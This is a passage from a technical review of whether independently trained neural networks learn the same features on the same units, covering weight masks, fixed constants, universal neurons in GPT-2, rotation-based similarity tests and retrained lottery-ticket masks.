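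This mask is not very sparse. It removes about 8% of each unit's connections in the first layer, 12.5% in the next two, and half in the last, whereas pruning experiments often remove most of the weights. The paper also reports experiments that varied the proportion removed, in which sparsity alone did not produce strong identifiability. These experiments are better evidence, but they used random masks on an easy task.

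A further experiment directly measured how the size of the weights would change if two units exchanged features. The data came from artificial clusters that varied in 2, 8 or 32 directions within a space of 128 inputs, and the networks had 64 units per hidden layer. With a mask alone, most swaps would have barely changed the size of the weights. Some would have reduced it, so in those cases training had not found the assignment of features to units with the smallest weights. Assignments can therefore differ in weight size without that difference determining where a feature ends up.

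### Adding constant weights

Lim and colleagues got much stronger results with *W-asymmetric networks*, which also use a mask but fix the masked connections at random constants. Two runs share both the mask and the constants. The constants have to be large. In one typical setting, their standard deviation was 1, compared with about 0.03 for the trained weights.

In the formula, F is no longer zero, and each unit starts with a large built-in function of its own. For a unit to take over another unit's feature, its trainable weights must cancel its own constants and reproduce the other unit's. Bürgin and colleagues show that when the constants dominate, swapping units i and j raises the sum of squared trainable weights by about 2‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²/μ, where μ is the fraction of connections that are trainable. This increase comes mainly from the constants, and differences between the two units' masks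 add little to it.

Lim and colleagues measured the barrier halfway between two networks, for at least five pairs of each kind:

| Network and data | Standard | Standard, after weight matching | W-asymmetric, no matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 0.934 |
| ResNet-20 at 8 times the width, CIFAR-10 | 2.640 | 0.509 | 0.031 |
| Graph network, citations between papers | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.095 |

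The W-asymmetric networks had lower barriers without matching than the standard networks had with it. Activations are more direct evidence about individual units. Bürgin and colleagues summed the correlations between same-numbered units in two runs and compared the total with the totals for the best possible pairing and for random pairings. With large enough constants, pairing by number gave a total close to the best, while random pairings gave much lower ones. This held throughout training for plain networks on MNIST and ResNets on CIFAR-10, although averaging the ResNets without matching worked only partly.

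Even large constants can fail to tie features to units if the data are simple enough. On the artificial clusters, averaging two W-asymmetric networks reduced training accuracy by 46.4 percentage points when the data varied in 2 directions, by 15.7 points for 8 directions and by 6.1 points for 32. Each condition had only two pairs of networks, but the theory predicts this order. Constants matter only through their effect on inputs that occur. When the data vary in two directions, the built-in functions of 64 units are 64 points in a plane, so some must be close together, and units with nearby points can swap with little effect. For m units and k directions, the smallest gap scales with √k · m^(−2/k). With 64 units, m^(−2/k) is 1/64 for two directions, 0.35 for eight and 0.77 for 32.

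The same reasoning probably explains why Lim and colleagues failed to break the symmetry by fixing only the biases, the constants that a network adds to each unit's input. A fixed bias distinguishes each unit by only one number, so many units have nearly the same value.

### Moving the target of weight decay

Another method, *syre* ("symmetry removal"), leaves every weight trainable. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, designed it for a different purpose, to stop training from getting stuck with duplicate units. They add a fixed random offset to every weight and apply weight decay only to the trainable part. This is equivalent to ordinary training with weight decay towards a random point instead of zero.

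Two units can still exchange all their weights under *syre* without changing the network's function, but the penalty usually changes. Let u₁ and u₂ be the full weight vectors of the two units, c₁ and c₂ the points towards which weight decay pulls them, and γ the strength of the decay. Expanding the squares shows that a swap changes the penalty by

2γ (u₁ − u₂) · (c₁ − c₂)

Ziyin and colleagues prove that even a tiny random offset removes every symmetry of this sort with probability one, provided the symmetries can be listed one by one. They also prove that the effect's strength scales with γ times the offset's size. A tiny offset therefore satisfies the theorem but hardly affects which unit learns what, and the same can be true of a mask that satisfies Lim and colleagues' theorem. In Bürgin and colleagues' tests, matching still lowered the barrier between *syre* ResNets, so the offsets had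 not fully determined which unit learned what.

### The price of a fixed identity

Constants large enough to tie features to particular units also limit which features a network can learn. If the trainable weights are small compared with the constants, each unit stays close to the random function it started with. Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer network in this state cannot closely approximate certain targets as simple as a single ReLU unit unless its output weights or number of units grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

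Lim and colleagues also found that asymmetric networks trained more slowly and had lower test accuracy. Standard ResNets took 11 epochs (passes through the data) on average to reach 70% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the most asymmetric ones took up to 72. Across 10,000 small ResNets of each kind, test accuracy averaged 73.8% for the standard design and 64.0% for the W-asymmetric one, which also had about a fifth fewer trainable weights.

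Averaging two W-asymmetric networks leaves their shared constants unchanged, so if the constants dominate, the average will resemble both networks even if they learned little in common. Bürgin and colleagues show that if the trainable part of each unit's response is at most a fraction β of the constant part, the error from averaging one ReLU layer is at most proportional to β^(3/2). When the constants dominate, a low barrier is therefore weak evidence that two runs learned the same features. So is agreement between same-numbered units, because the experimenter gave both runs the same constants. Lim and colleagues also warn that large constants may change training in ways unrelated to symmetry.

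The runs still ended at different weights. Pairs of W-asymmetric graph networks were almost as far apart as standard pairs, with an average distance per weight of 0.000159 compared with 0.000174, yet their barrier was only 0.069, compared with 1.448 for standard pairs. One possible reason is that many of the weight differences lie in directions where the inputs hardly vary, so they have little effect on what the units compute.

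### Where the theory's assumptions fail

Real inputs do not lie exactly in a k-dimensional subspace, and even a little variation outside it can make the exact realisation cost infinite. Bürgin and colleagues therefore also define a relaxed cost, which allows some error in exchange for smaller weights. They show that two units that agree on the k main directions also nearly agree on real inputs, as long as little variance lies outside those directions and the units' weights are not too large.

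The condition on weights matters for masks. Suppose ε is 0.1 and each input in the earlier example has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Unit 1 computes s with an error of about 0.01. Unit 2 multiplies its faint copy of s by 10, which also multiplies the noise, so its error is about 0.1. Noise can therefore strengthen the tie between a feature and the unit with the clearest copy of its input.

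For ReLU units, the proofs also require the data to include enough inputs together with their exact negatives. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so they fail this condition when they pass directly to the next layer. The authors expect their results to hold under weaker conditions but have not proved it.

The analysis also treats one layer at a time. In a deep network, reordering the units in one layer reorders the inputs to the next, which the paper accounts for with a separate penalty. The penalty for exchanging two inputs is large only if the next layer's constants differ between them and the inputs also differ on the data. The theory does not model training, during which the inputs to every layer after the first keep changing.

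Transformers are harder still because attention has continuous symmetries that a mask on individual weights may not remove. Bürgin and colleagues trained small image transformers on CIFAR-10 and found that a mask alone left the barrier about as high as in the standard model. Constants with a standard deviation of 1 substantially raised the averaged network's accuracy, but it stayed well below that of the original networks. Doubling the constants made the models harder to train.

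The result that masks have little effect applies to masks drawn at random, not to those made by pruning a trained network. If a unit detected a curve in the original network, its surviving connections probably give that curve a low realisation cost, and they may give other features a high one. The theorem that all units are nearly equal does not apply to a pruned mask, though the formula for realisation cost still does.

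## What independently trained dense networks share

Dense networks provide the baseline for judging how alike the runs of a sparse network are. Dense networks trained from different seeds have a lot in common at the level of whole layers, but much less at the level of single units. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) studied five runs of GPT-2 small and found that only about 5.7% of the neurons in one run had a close counterpart in another. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) matched the coordinates of 12 language models and measured an average correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation of the coordinates. But *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine runs of Pythia-70m and found that a single rotation let a sparse autoencoder trained on one run work almost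 as well on another.

All three studies ignore unit numbers, which are arbitrary in a dense network. A sparse network could therefore differ from this baseline if more of its features recur or if the recurring features return to the same units.

### Four image classifiers

Li and colleagues were the first to systematically test what they called convergent learning, the tendency of separate runs to arrive at the same features. Their four classifiers were based on AlexNet, a network from 2012, and reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy on ImageNet. The original AlexNet connected some layers to only half the channels before them so that the network would fit on two graphics processors. Li and colleagues removed this restriction so that any grouping of the units would come from training.

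On the ImageNet validation images, many units in the first network had no partner in the second with a correlation above 0.5:

| Convolutional layer | Units without a partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient standard, since one unit then accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance. In the first layer, where units mostly detect edges and patches of colour, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, left seven of the eight best first-layer pairs unchanged.

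A unit without a partner may detect something that the other network never learned, or something that the other network spreads over several units. For example, suppose two units in one network compute s and t, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, while two units in another compute s + t and s − t. Each unit then correlates at only 0.71 with its best partner, even though both pairs contain the same information.

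To check whether units without a one-to-one match corresponded to small groups of units, Li and colleagues predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. A good prediction used an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly in these layers, so most of the missing one-to-one matches there involved small groups of units. The method failed in layers 3 to 5, where the lowest prediction errors were between 0.38 and 0.44, compared with about 0.5 under the heaviest penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the deeper features really differed or their linear model was inadequate.

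Clustering the units showed what some of these groups detect. One group, with four units in one network and three in the other, responds to green objects. Another, with three units in each network, responds to red and magenta objects. Such groups meet the looser standard of belonging to the same feature family, but they fail the one-to-one standard because even the number of units can differ between networks.

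### Universal neurons in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, asked the same question about language models. They used five training runs each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and recorded activations on 100 million tokens of text. They studied neurons in the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position in the text separately.

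For each neuron in one run, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. A high correlation alone would not show that the two networks divide their features among neurons in the same way, because with thousands of candidates something will always match fairly well. So they also replaced each layer of the other network with random mixtures of its neurons, and found the best match among those. The *excess correlation* of neuron i is

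excessᵢ = average over the other runs of [ best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture ]

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. By this standard, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal in GPT-2 medium, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. They acknowledged that the threshold is arbitrary. It is also demanding. For example, if a neuron's best correlation is 0.75 and a random mixture reaches 0.3, the excess is only 0.45, so the neuron doesn't count as universal even though most people would call it similar to its best match.

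The 5.7% share that Nandan and colleagues reported comes from a checkpoint three quarters of the way through training, and it depends on the threshold. It rises to 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and falls to 2.4% with 0.6. They compared runs pair by pair, while Gurnee and colleagues first averaged over four other runs, so the two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable. On either definition and at any of these thresholds, most neurons lack a close counterpart.

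Neurons that recur across runs tend to recur in all of them. For universal neurons, the best match in the most similar run beat the best match in the least similar run by only 0.105 on average. This suggests that every run learns a common core, while a much larger remainder varies between runs. Nandan and colleagues found that over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints, and over 90% in the last two layers.

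Many universal neurons have simple descriptions. Some fire on a particular word, others when the previous token contains a comma, and others at certain positions in the text. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, GPT-2 medium has a universal neuron that fires on that letter and, less strongly, on tokens that begin with it. Universal neurons are usually silent and occasionally very active. The activations of other neurons tend to follow a bell curve, as you would expect if each one summed many unrelated features.

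A neuron can have more than one close counterpart in another network. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text. Few of the apparent duplicates had nearly identical weights, so they may respond alike to common inputs but differently to rare ones. A one-to-one matching would have to pair these neurons almost arbitrarily.

The types of neurons found at each depth recur more reliably across training runs than individual neurons do. In all five runs of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years, become more common after about the middle of the network. Near the end, neurons that lower the probability of such a set predominate. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern from the weights alone, without matching neurons between runs. The runs share it even though about 99% of their neurons fail the universality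 test.

Universal neurons may also matter more to the output. When Nandan and colleagues set the outputs of all universal neurons to zero, the model's predictions changed substantially. Doing the same to all the non-universal neurons, about 94% of the MLP neurons, had little effect. This result is surprising and needs repeating in other models. Removing the first layer's universal neurons did far more damage than removing those in deeper layers.

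### Rotating the axes

The random mixtures in Gurnee and colleagues' baseline are one case of a more general test. If a layer has n units, its response to an input is a point in n-dimensional space, with one axis per unit. Rotating all the points together changes what each axis measures but preserves the distance between every pair of points. Many standard measures of similarity between networks are unaffected by rotations. Once differences in scale are removed, these measures would give a perfect score to the networks that compute (s, t) and (s + t, s − t), even though no unit in one matches a unit in the other.

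Researchers can test whether individual units recur by comparing how well two networks match before and after rotating one of them. The axes are arbitrary if the match stays the same, but if it gets worse they are *privileged*, which means that separate networks tend to put the same information on single units.

Nonlinear functions can give a network privileged axes. Applying ReLU to the point (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating the point first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. So rotating the activations on both sides of a ReLU generally changes the function the network computes, although reordering them the same way on both sides does not.

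Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, pointed out that scoring a match by pairing every unit with its best partner favours large networks. Suppose that networks X and Y have three units each, that X's units are uncorrelated with Y's, and that Z has six units, three copied from X and three from Y. Under best-partner matching, X and Y score 0 with each other, but each scores 1 with Z. Khosla and Williams instead give every unit in a network the same total weight and pair the weight between the two networks to get the highest correlation. Three of Z's units have no counterpart in X, so half the weight goes to uncorrelated pairs and the score between X and Z is 0.5. With this measure, they found that individual units agree across networks above chance, even in deep layers.

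*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding to networks with different architectures and training objectives, and to comparisons between networks and brains. The privileged axes also kept the number of active neurons low and reduced the wiring that later stages need. Limiting the number of nonzero weights might therefore strengthen the agreement between runs, although these networks were not trained with such a limit.

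De Varda and colleagues applied the test to language models. They ran the models on 627 sentences and matched the coordinates of Pythia-160M's residual stream to those of the other models, including a second Pythia-160M with a different seed. Rotation lowered the match for all 12 pairs, by an average of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The two Pythia-160M runs had the closest match, at 0.30, but rotation lowered it about as much as it did for the other pairs.

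If the 768 coordinates were uncorrelated and varied equally, the best match to any one of them after a random rotation would be about 0.12. The actual match is 0.25 because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a random axis picks up a good deal of the common variation. The raw correlation of 0.27 is therefore almost meaningless without the rotated baseline.

De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and it beat the original coordinates by a wide margin for every model. The models therefore share far more structure than a comparison of individual coordinates shows. In vision networks, the original coordinates are much closer to the best possible ones. The choice of component may partly explain the difference, because the residual stream, unlike MLP neurons, has no ReLU-like function acting on each coordinate. The study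 also averaged activations over each sentence, which would hide a coordinate that fires on a single comma.

Training produces most of the small preference for the original coordinates. In pairs of Pythia runs at five sizes, the gap between original and rotated coordinates averaged 0.003 before training (not significantly different from zero) and 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest the cause may be Adam, a common training method that scales each weight's update separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

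### Autoencoder features from two networks

If features lie along directions that differ from run to run, comparing neurons will miss many shared features. Bricken and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on two one-layer transformers with different random seeds and looked for features with similar activations across the two models. Most features were similar, and features from one model resembled those from the other more than they resembled their own model's neurons. Bricken and colleagues took this as a sign that features have some existence beyond individual models, but took no position on whether models are really composed of them.

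The comparison favors features because each transformer had 512 neurons, while the main autoencoder had 4,096 features, so a feature had eight times as many possible partners. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that even autoencoders trained on the same network differ in many of the features they learn, so a feature can be missing from a second network's dictionary even though that network uses it. Neurons may sometimes be the more stable choice. In most of the configurations that *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested on one language model, over half of the features that recurred between dictionaries corresponded to single neurons.

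McCann used a stricter test than matching feature directions. He trained an autoencoder on one Pythia-70m run and applied it to the activations of another. At every internal site, it reconstructed them worse than a constant would have, even though 98% of the features had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.5 in the other run's dictionary. (Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) When McCann first applied the rotation that best aligned the two runs' activations, the autoencoder explained a share of variance within 0.025 of what it explained on its own run.

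McCann concludes that separate runs compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a random rotation. He supports this with two measurements of the rotation matrix R, which has d = 512 rows and columns. Its distance from the identity matrix is close to √(2d), and its eigenvalues are spread around the unit circle as they would be for a random rotation. But a random reordering of the coordinates would pass both tests. For any rotation or reordering,

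‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

where tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a reordering, that sum is the number of coordinates that stay in place, which averages 1, so the distance is again within about 0.1% of √(2d). The eigenvalues of a large random reordering are also spread almost evenly around the circle.

De Varda and colleagues' results suggest that the residual streams of separate runs differ by something close to a general rotation, with a slight preference for certain axes that McCann's two tests would be unlikely to detect. If the runs differed only by a reordering, matching the original coordinates would give the best possible score, but it falls far short.

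The 98% figure remains puzzling because, after a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match for a direction among several thousand others would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2. McCann explains that the directions the autoencoder writes in line up while those it reads from are rotated, but a rotation of the network's coordinates should affect both. The autoencoder works after rotation, which is better evidence of shared structure than the similarity of its directions.

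### Curve detectors as a family

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 show how two training runs can learn the same family of features without learning the same individual features. Suppose one run has ten detectors spaced evenly around the circle, at 0°, 36°, 72° and so on, and another has ten at 18°, 54°, 90° and so on. Each detector in the second run falls halfway between two in the first, so no pair matches well. Both runs can still detect a curve at any orientation, and combining two neighbouring detectors from one run approximates the detector between them in the other fairly well.

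The wiring of the family can also recur in a way that doesn't depend on its members. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues found that the weights feeding each curve detector turn along with its preferred orientation. Let w(a, b) be the grid of weights from an early detector for orientation a to a later one for orientation b. The rotation pattern is then

w(a + θ, b + θ) = R_θ w(a, b)

where R_θ turns the grid through the angle θ. If this holds, knowing the weights for each difference b − a is enough to work out the rest. Two networks with detectors at different orientations could therefore have the same wiring rule without having a single weight in common. In practice the match can only be approximate, because the weights lie on a small square grid that cannot turn smoothly.

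Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. The recurrence is more impressive because these architectures are quite different, not just two seeds of one design. But finding a similar detector in each network doesn't establish that the whole family of curve detectors has the same spacing or wiring.

Counting curve neurons can understate the range of curve orientations a network detects. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder on the branch of layer 3b where the known curve detectors are concentrated, then tested its features on artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known neurons, while others filled gaps between the orientations those neurons cover.

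Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the last was an artefact and trained two more autoencoders with heavier sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double feature became weaker and the single ones stronger. This supports the idea that the neuron carries two separate features, but it also means that the list of features in the family depends on the sparsity penalty the researcher chooses.

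All of Gorton's results come from one trained network, so they don't show whether a second training run of InceptionV1 would produce neurons with gaps at the same orientations, or whether similar directions would fill those gaps.

### Features that the observer selects or the data force

Olah and colleagues proposed, as one of three speculative claims, that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. One objection is that researchers looking at pictures of what excites each unit notice the detectors they already have words for, such as curve detectors. They can easily skip a unit that responds to an odd mixture of textures, and then nobody looks for its counterpart in another network. Striking examples from several networks could therefore look like universality even if most of what each network learned was unique.

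Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by first selecting neurons by how strongly their activations correlated across networks, then interpreting them. Most of these universal neurons were interpretable, so the observer's choices don't fully explain why recognisable detectors recur. But only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal. The results support the claim that some features are universal, but count against extending it to most neurons. The method was not designed to find features spread over many neurons, so it can't settle whether those are universal.

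Networks may also share features because of the data they are trained on. Detecting edges is probably useful for any network trained on photographs, whatever its design, and detecting common words is useful for a language model. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions in image networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and found a set that recurred across them. No single architecture or training objective can explain this set, and the most obvious remaining cause is the structure of natural images.

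How similar networks become also seems to depend on the task. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that harder tasks have fewer good solutions, so networks that solve them should be more alike. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) gives a small example, with three seeds per condition. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1 that ignores rotations, models trained on different single tasks scored as low as 0.48 (leaving aside one task that the models failed to learn on its own). Models trained on two tasks at once all scored above 0.84 with each other. Training on more tasks also made different seeds of the same model more alike.

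All of this is consistent with Olah and colleagues' hope for a catalogue of features that holds for many models, since a feature that every network has to learn from the data is an ideal entry. But it weakens the inference from a shared feature to a shared mechanism, because the data may determine what a network has to detect but not how it detects it. *Contravariance Theory* cites a 2025 result of this kind. In recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, harder tasks made the learned dynamics more similar across seeds but the weights more different.

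### How to test for the same family

A convincing test of whether two runs have the same curve family would measure four properties. The first is coverage, which can be measured without matching units between the networks. The experimenter shows both networks the same artificial curves, at every orientation and several radii, and records the family's strongest response to each curve. The test should include directions as well as neurons, since Gorton's results show that coverage can appear to have gaps when only neurons are measured. Artificial curves also help distinguish detectors that respond alike to natural images, such as a curve detector and a detector for a texture that usually accompanies curves.

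Spacing is the set of angles between neighbouring detectors' preferred orientations. Two evenly spaced families offset by 18° have identical spacing, so the comparison should allow one family to rotate as a whole. The offset is still worth reporting because it helps show whether the data determine where the detectors sit. If they do, the offset between runs should usually be small, since photographs contain many horizontal and vertical lines. If the offset varies at random, the data determine only that the detectors cover the circle. When the detectors come from an autoencoder, both runs need the same dictionary size and sparsity penalty, because these affect how finely the autoencoder divides the circle.

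To compare wiring, the experimenter can estimate w as a function of b − a in each run. The two functions should agree more closely than functions estimated the same way for randomly chosen units in the same layers. This comparison would distinguish between a run that builds curve detectors from earlier curve detectors and one that builds them directly from short edges, even if the finished detectors respond identically.

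Testing whether the family has the same causal effect in each run requires an intervention. If it does, removing the whole family without further training should damage the same outputs by similar amounts. The control should remove the same number of other units with similar activity levels. Removing one detector at a time would be less informative because its neighbours can partly compensate for its loss.

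None of the studies above measures all four properties across seeds, and two runs could easily match on some but differ on others. For example, both might have curve detectors that cover the same orientations with the same spacing, but one might use them mainly to recognise wheels and the other mainly faces. The runs would then share a feature family but not the circuits that use it.

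## Experiments that retrain networks with sparse weights

Random masks usually let features move between units, but most retraining experiments use masks made by pruning. These masks probably make it easy for a unit to compute its old feature, so they are the most likely to bring features back to their old units.

### Lottery tickets

Most of these masks come from iterative magnitude pruning, which alternates between deleting weights and training. In each round, Adnan and colleagues delete the smallest 20% of the remaining weights across the whole network, then train the rest for another 50 epochs (20 on ImageNet). After n rounds, 0.8ⁿ of the weights remain, so ten rounds leave about 11%.

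In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin showed that a small network trained under such a mask could match the accuracy of the dense network, as long as every surviving weight started at the same value as in the first run. They called the mask and those starting weights together a winning ticket, and the idea that dense networks contain such tickets is the lottery ticket hypothesis. The same mask did worse with new random weights. In 2020 Frankle and colleagues found that for larger networks the surviving weights had to go back to their values from some way into the first run, rather than from its start, a step known as rewinding.

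Adnan and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Evci and colleagues that a ticket in effect relearns the original pruned solution, and their own measurements support it. They trained one ticket five times with the data in different orders, and the resulting networks disagreed on 3.5% of their CIFAR-10 predictions, compared with 9.3% for five networks trained and pruned separately from different seeds. The loss barrier between a ticket and its dense original also stayed low through successive rounds of pruning, once they had corrected the averaged network's activations with REPAIR. Paul and colleagues, who did not use that correction, had reached a different conclusion in 2023.

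When features return in a retrained ticket, the cause could be the pruned mask or the weights, because the ticket keeps both from the original run. Its units may already have begun to specialise by the rewind point, in which case some of the features were never lost. Separating the two explanations requires training a network that combines the mask from one run with the weights from another.

### Fitting a mask to a second run

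Adnan and colleagues suspected that a mask does badly with new starting weights because its units are in the wrong order for the new network. For example, suppose unit 1 in network A learned a feature from inputs 1 and 2, and unit 2 learned another from inputs 3 and 4. Pruning keeps those connections and deletes the others. In network B, the two features are developing on the opposite units, and after 20 epochs the incoming weights of unit 1 are (0.1, −0.1, 0.8, 0.7). A's mask reduces them to (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0), which discards almost everything the unit has learned. If we first swap the mask's two rows, the unit keeps (0, 0, 0.8, 0.7).

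To do this for a whole network, they trained A and B as dense networks for 200 epochs, matched their units by activation, and pruned A to get a mask M. They then reordered the mask for each layer ℓ as

M′_ℓ = P_ℓ M_ℓ P_{ℓ−1}ᵀ

where P_ℓ is the reordering that matches A's units in that layer to B's. The factor on the right reorders the layer's inputs to match. Finally, they took B back to an early checkpoint, applied M′ and trained again. For comparison they trained B under the unaltered mask M, and A under M from its own checkpoint (the ordinary ticket).

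With 90% of the weights removed, the test accuracies were:

| Network and data | Original start | New start, reordered mask | New start, unaltered mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.15% | 89.38% | 88.68% |
| ResNet-20 at 4 times the width, CIFAR-100 | 75.35% | 72.48% | 71.05% |

On CIFAR-10, the unaltered mask lowered accuracy by 2.47 percentage points, and reordering the units recovered 0.70 of them, or about 28%. On CIFAR-100, reordering recovered a third of the loss. The order of the units therefore explains part of the loss, but most of it remains on both datasets.

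Wider networks did better. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, again with 90% of the weights removed, training from the epoch-25 checkpoint gave:

| Width | Original start | Reordered mask | Unaltered mask | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.43% | 89.97% | 88.78% | 45% |
| 4 | 95.61% | 94.90% | 94.20% | 50% |
| 8 | 96.02% | 95.78% | 95.20% | 71% |
| 16 | 96.19% | 96.11% | 95.66% | 85% |

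These shares are rough. At normal width, the share varies from 15% to 48% as the rewind point moves between epochs 5 and 100. At 16 times the width, the gap is only half a percentage point, about as large as the spread between repeated runs of the ticket. The wider network also has about 256 times as many weights, so far more connections remain after pruning, and it may be less sensitive to which ones they are. CIFAR-100 with 97% of the weights removed is a harder test with wider gaps. The share recovered by reordering still rose with width there, from 45% at normal width to 64% at 16 times the width, with rewinding to epoch 50.

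The benefit of reordering the mask also depends on the architecture. For VGG11, an older and plainer design, reordering closed about 95% of the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 at normal width, with 90% of the weights removed and training restarted from epoch 50. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with training restarted from epoch 25, the unaltered mask lowered accuracy by 3.2 points at 80% sparsity, 6.0 at 90% and 7.3 at 95%. Reordering recovered between 27% and 28% of the loss at each sparsity level.

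Adnan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to imperfect matching. On ImageNet they matched activations on only a small part of the training data, and the loss barrier between the matched dense networks stayed higher than on CIFAR. They expect a better match to give a better mask. They may be right, but the same results would appear if A and B had learned partly different features, because some of A's units would then have no counterpart in B for any algorithm to find. Greater width could help in either case, by making a match easier to find or by leading both networks to learn more of the same features.

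Sharma and colleagues had already given evidence that the order of the units matters for pruned networks. According to Adnan and colleagues, Sharma's group found that a single reordering could align two networks throughout training and also align their successive pruned versions. For certain networks, a reordered mask could then be reused without any loss of test accuracy. Adnan and colleagues' results suggest that these networks are among the most favourable cases and that ImageNet is near the least favourable.

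### Why the second network must be partly trained

The method hardly works from truly random weights. At epoch 0, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 reached 89.45% with its original start, 88.59% with the reordered mask and 88.47% with the unaltered one. The 0.12-point difference between the two masks is within the variation between runs. The paper's title refers to sparse training from random initialisation, but its gains come from networks that have already trained for several epochs with all their weights.

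B's weights are equally likely to start in any order, and ordinary training preserves this symmetry, so shuffling A's mask at random would not change B's average accuracy at any checkpoint. The unaltered mask is therefore as good a control as a shuffled one. A reordered mask can beat it only because the reordering fits this particular B, so the gain measures how much B's weights at the rewind point already determine which unit should have which connections.

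The weights at epoch 0 determine very little that the mask can use. In a dense network, the random initialization determines which unit will learn which feature, but the unit ordering in this experiment comes from B's dense run. Deleting 90% of the weights at the start may change training so much that the units no longer learn the same features as in that run.

The units' roles seem to become identifiable early in training. In one test, Adnan and colleagues matched the fully trained A to B as it was after five of its 200 epochs. With 90% of the weights removed and a rewind point of epoch 20, the reordered mask gave 89.16% accuracy, compared with 89.50% for a match to the finished B and 88.83% for the unaltered mask. The early match thus gave about half the gain of the later one, but its 0.33-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.51 points. At 95% sparsity, the early match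 gave almost no gain.

A mismatched mask does more harm when the weights are rewound to a later checkpoint. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at 97% sparsity, moving the rewind point from epoch 0 to epoch 100 raised the ticket's accuracy from 86.03% to 89.06%. With the reordered mask, accuracy rose slightly, from 85.61% to 85.95%, and with the unaltered mask it fell from 85.60% to 84.64%. You would expect this if B's units had settled into features that A's mask does not suit and had trouble changing once most of their connections were gone.

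### Does the mask or the start decide?

Adnan and colleagues' figures on disagreement allow a rough comparison of the two. Networks can disagree only on images that at least one of them gets wrong, so less accurate networks tend to disagree more. Dividing the disagreement by the average error rate roughly corrects for this:

| What the five runs have in common | Disagreement, CIFAR-10 | Divided by error rate, CIFAR-10 | Divided by error rate, CIFAR-100 |
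|---|---|---|---|
| Mask and starting weights | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Mask, reordered for each run | 10.7% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Mask, unaltered | 11.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neither | 9.3% | 1.04 | 1.01 |

Runs that shared only a mask made predictions no more alike than runs that shared neither a mask nor starting weights. Predictions were clearly more alike only when runs shared both. The starting weights therefore seem to affect predictions much more than the mask does.

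The runs from new starts also made different mistakes from one another. Combining the five networks with reordered masks raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from an average of 89.38% to 91.75%, while combining the five tickets raised it only from 91.15% to 91.43%. This diversity is useful for combining networks, and Adnan and colleagues present it as an advantage of their method. It also counts against the idea that a reordered mask reproduces the original solution unit by unit.

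One reported result points the other way. For a ResNet-20 at four times the normal width, the loss landscape spanned by the dense network, its ticket and the network with the reordered mask had only small barriers after matching, so the three networks appear to lie in one basin. But networks in one basin can still differ a good deal in what they compute, and low barriers between wide networks are poor evidence that their individual units correspond.

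The only way to find out whether a feature came back to its old unit is to examine the units, because neither accuracy nor disagreement between networks' predictions can settle it. Two networks could have the same edge and curve detectors on the same units and still classify a blurred photograph differently because of their last few layers. They could also reach the same accuracy with different detectors throughout.

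The five runs under the unaltered mask would be ideal for this. They have the same wiring but different starts, so a unit's number means the same thing in each of them. For every layer, one could add up the correlations between same-numbered units in two runs, as Bürgin and colleagues did for networks with random masks, and compare this total S_same with the totals for random pairs and for the best one-to-one matching:

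I = (S_same − S_random) / (S_best − S_random)

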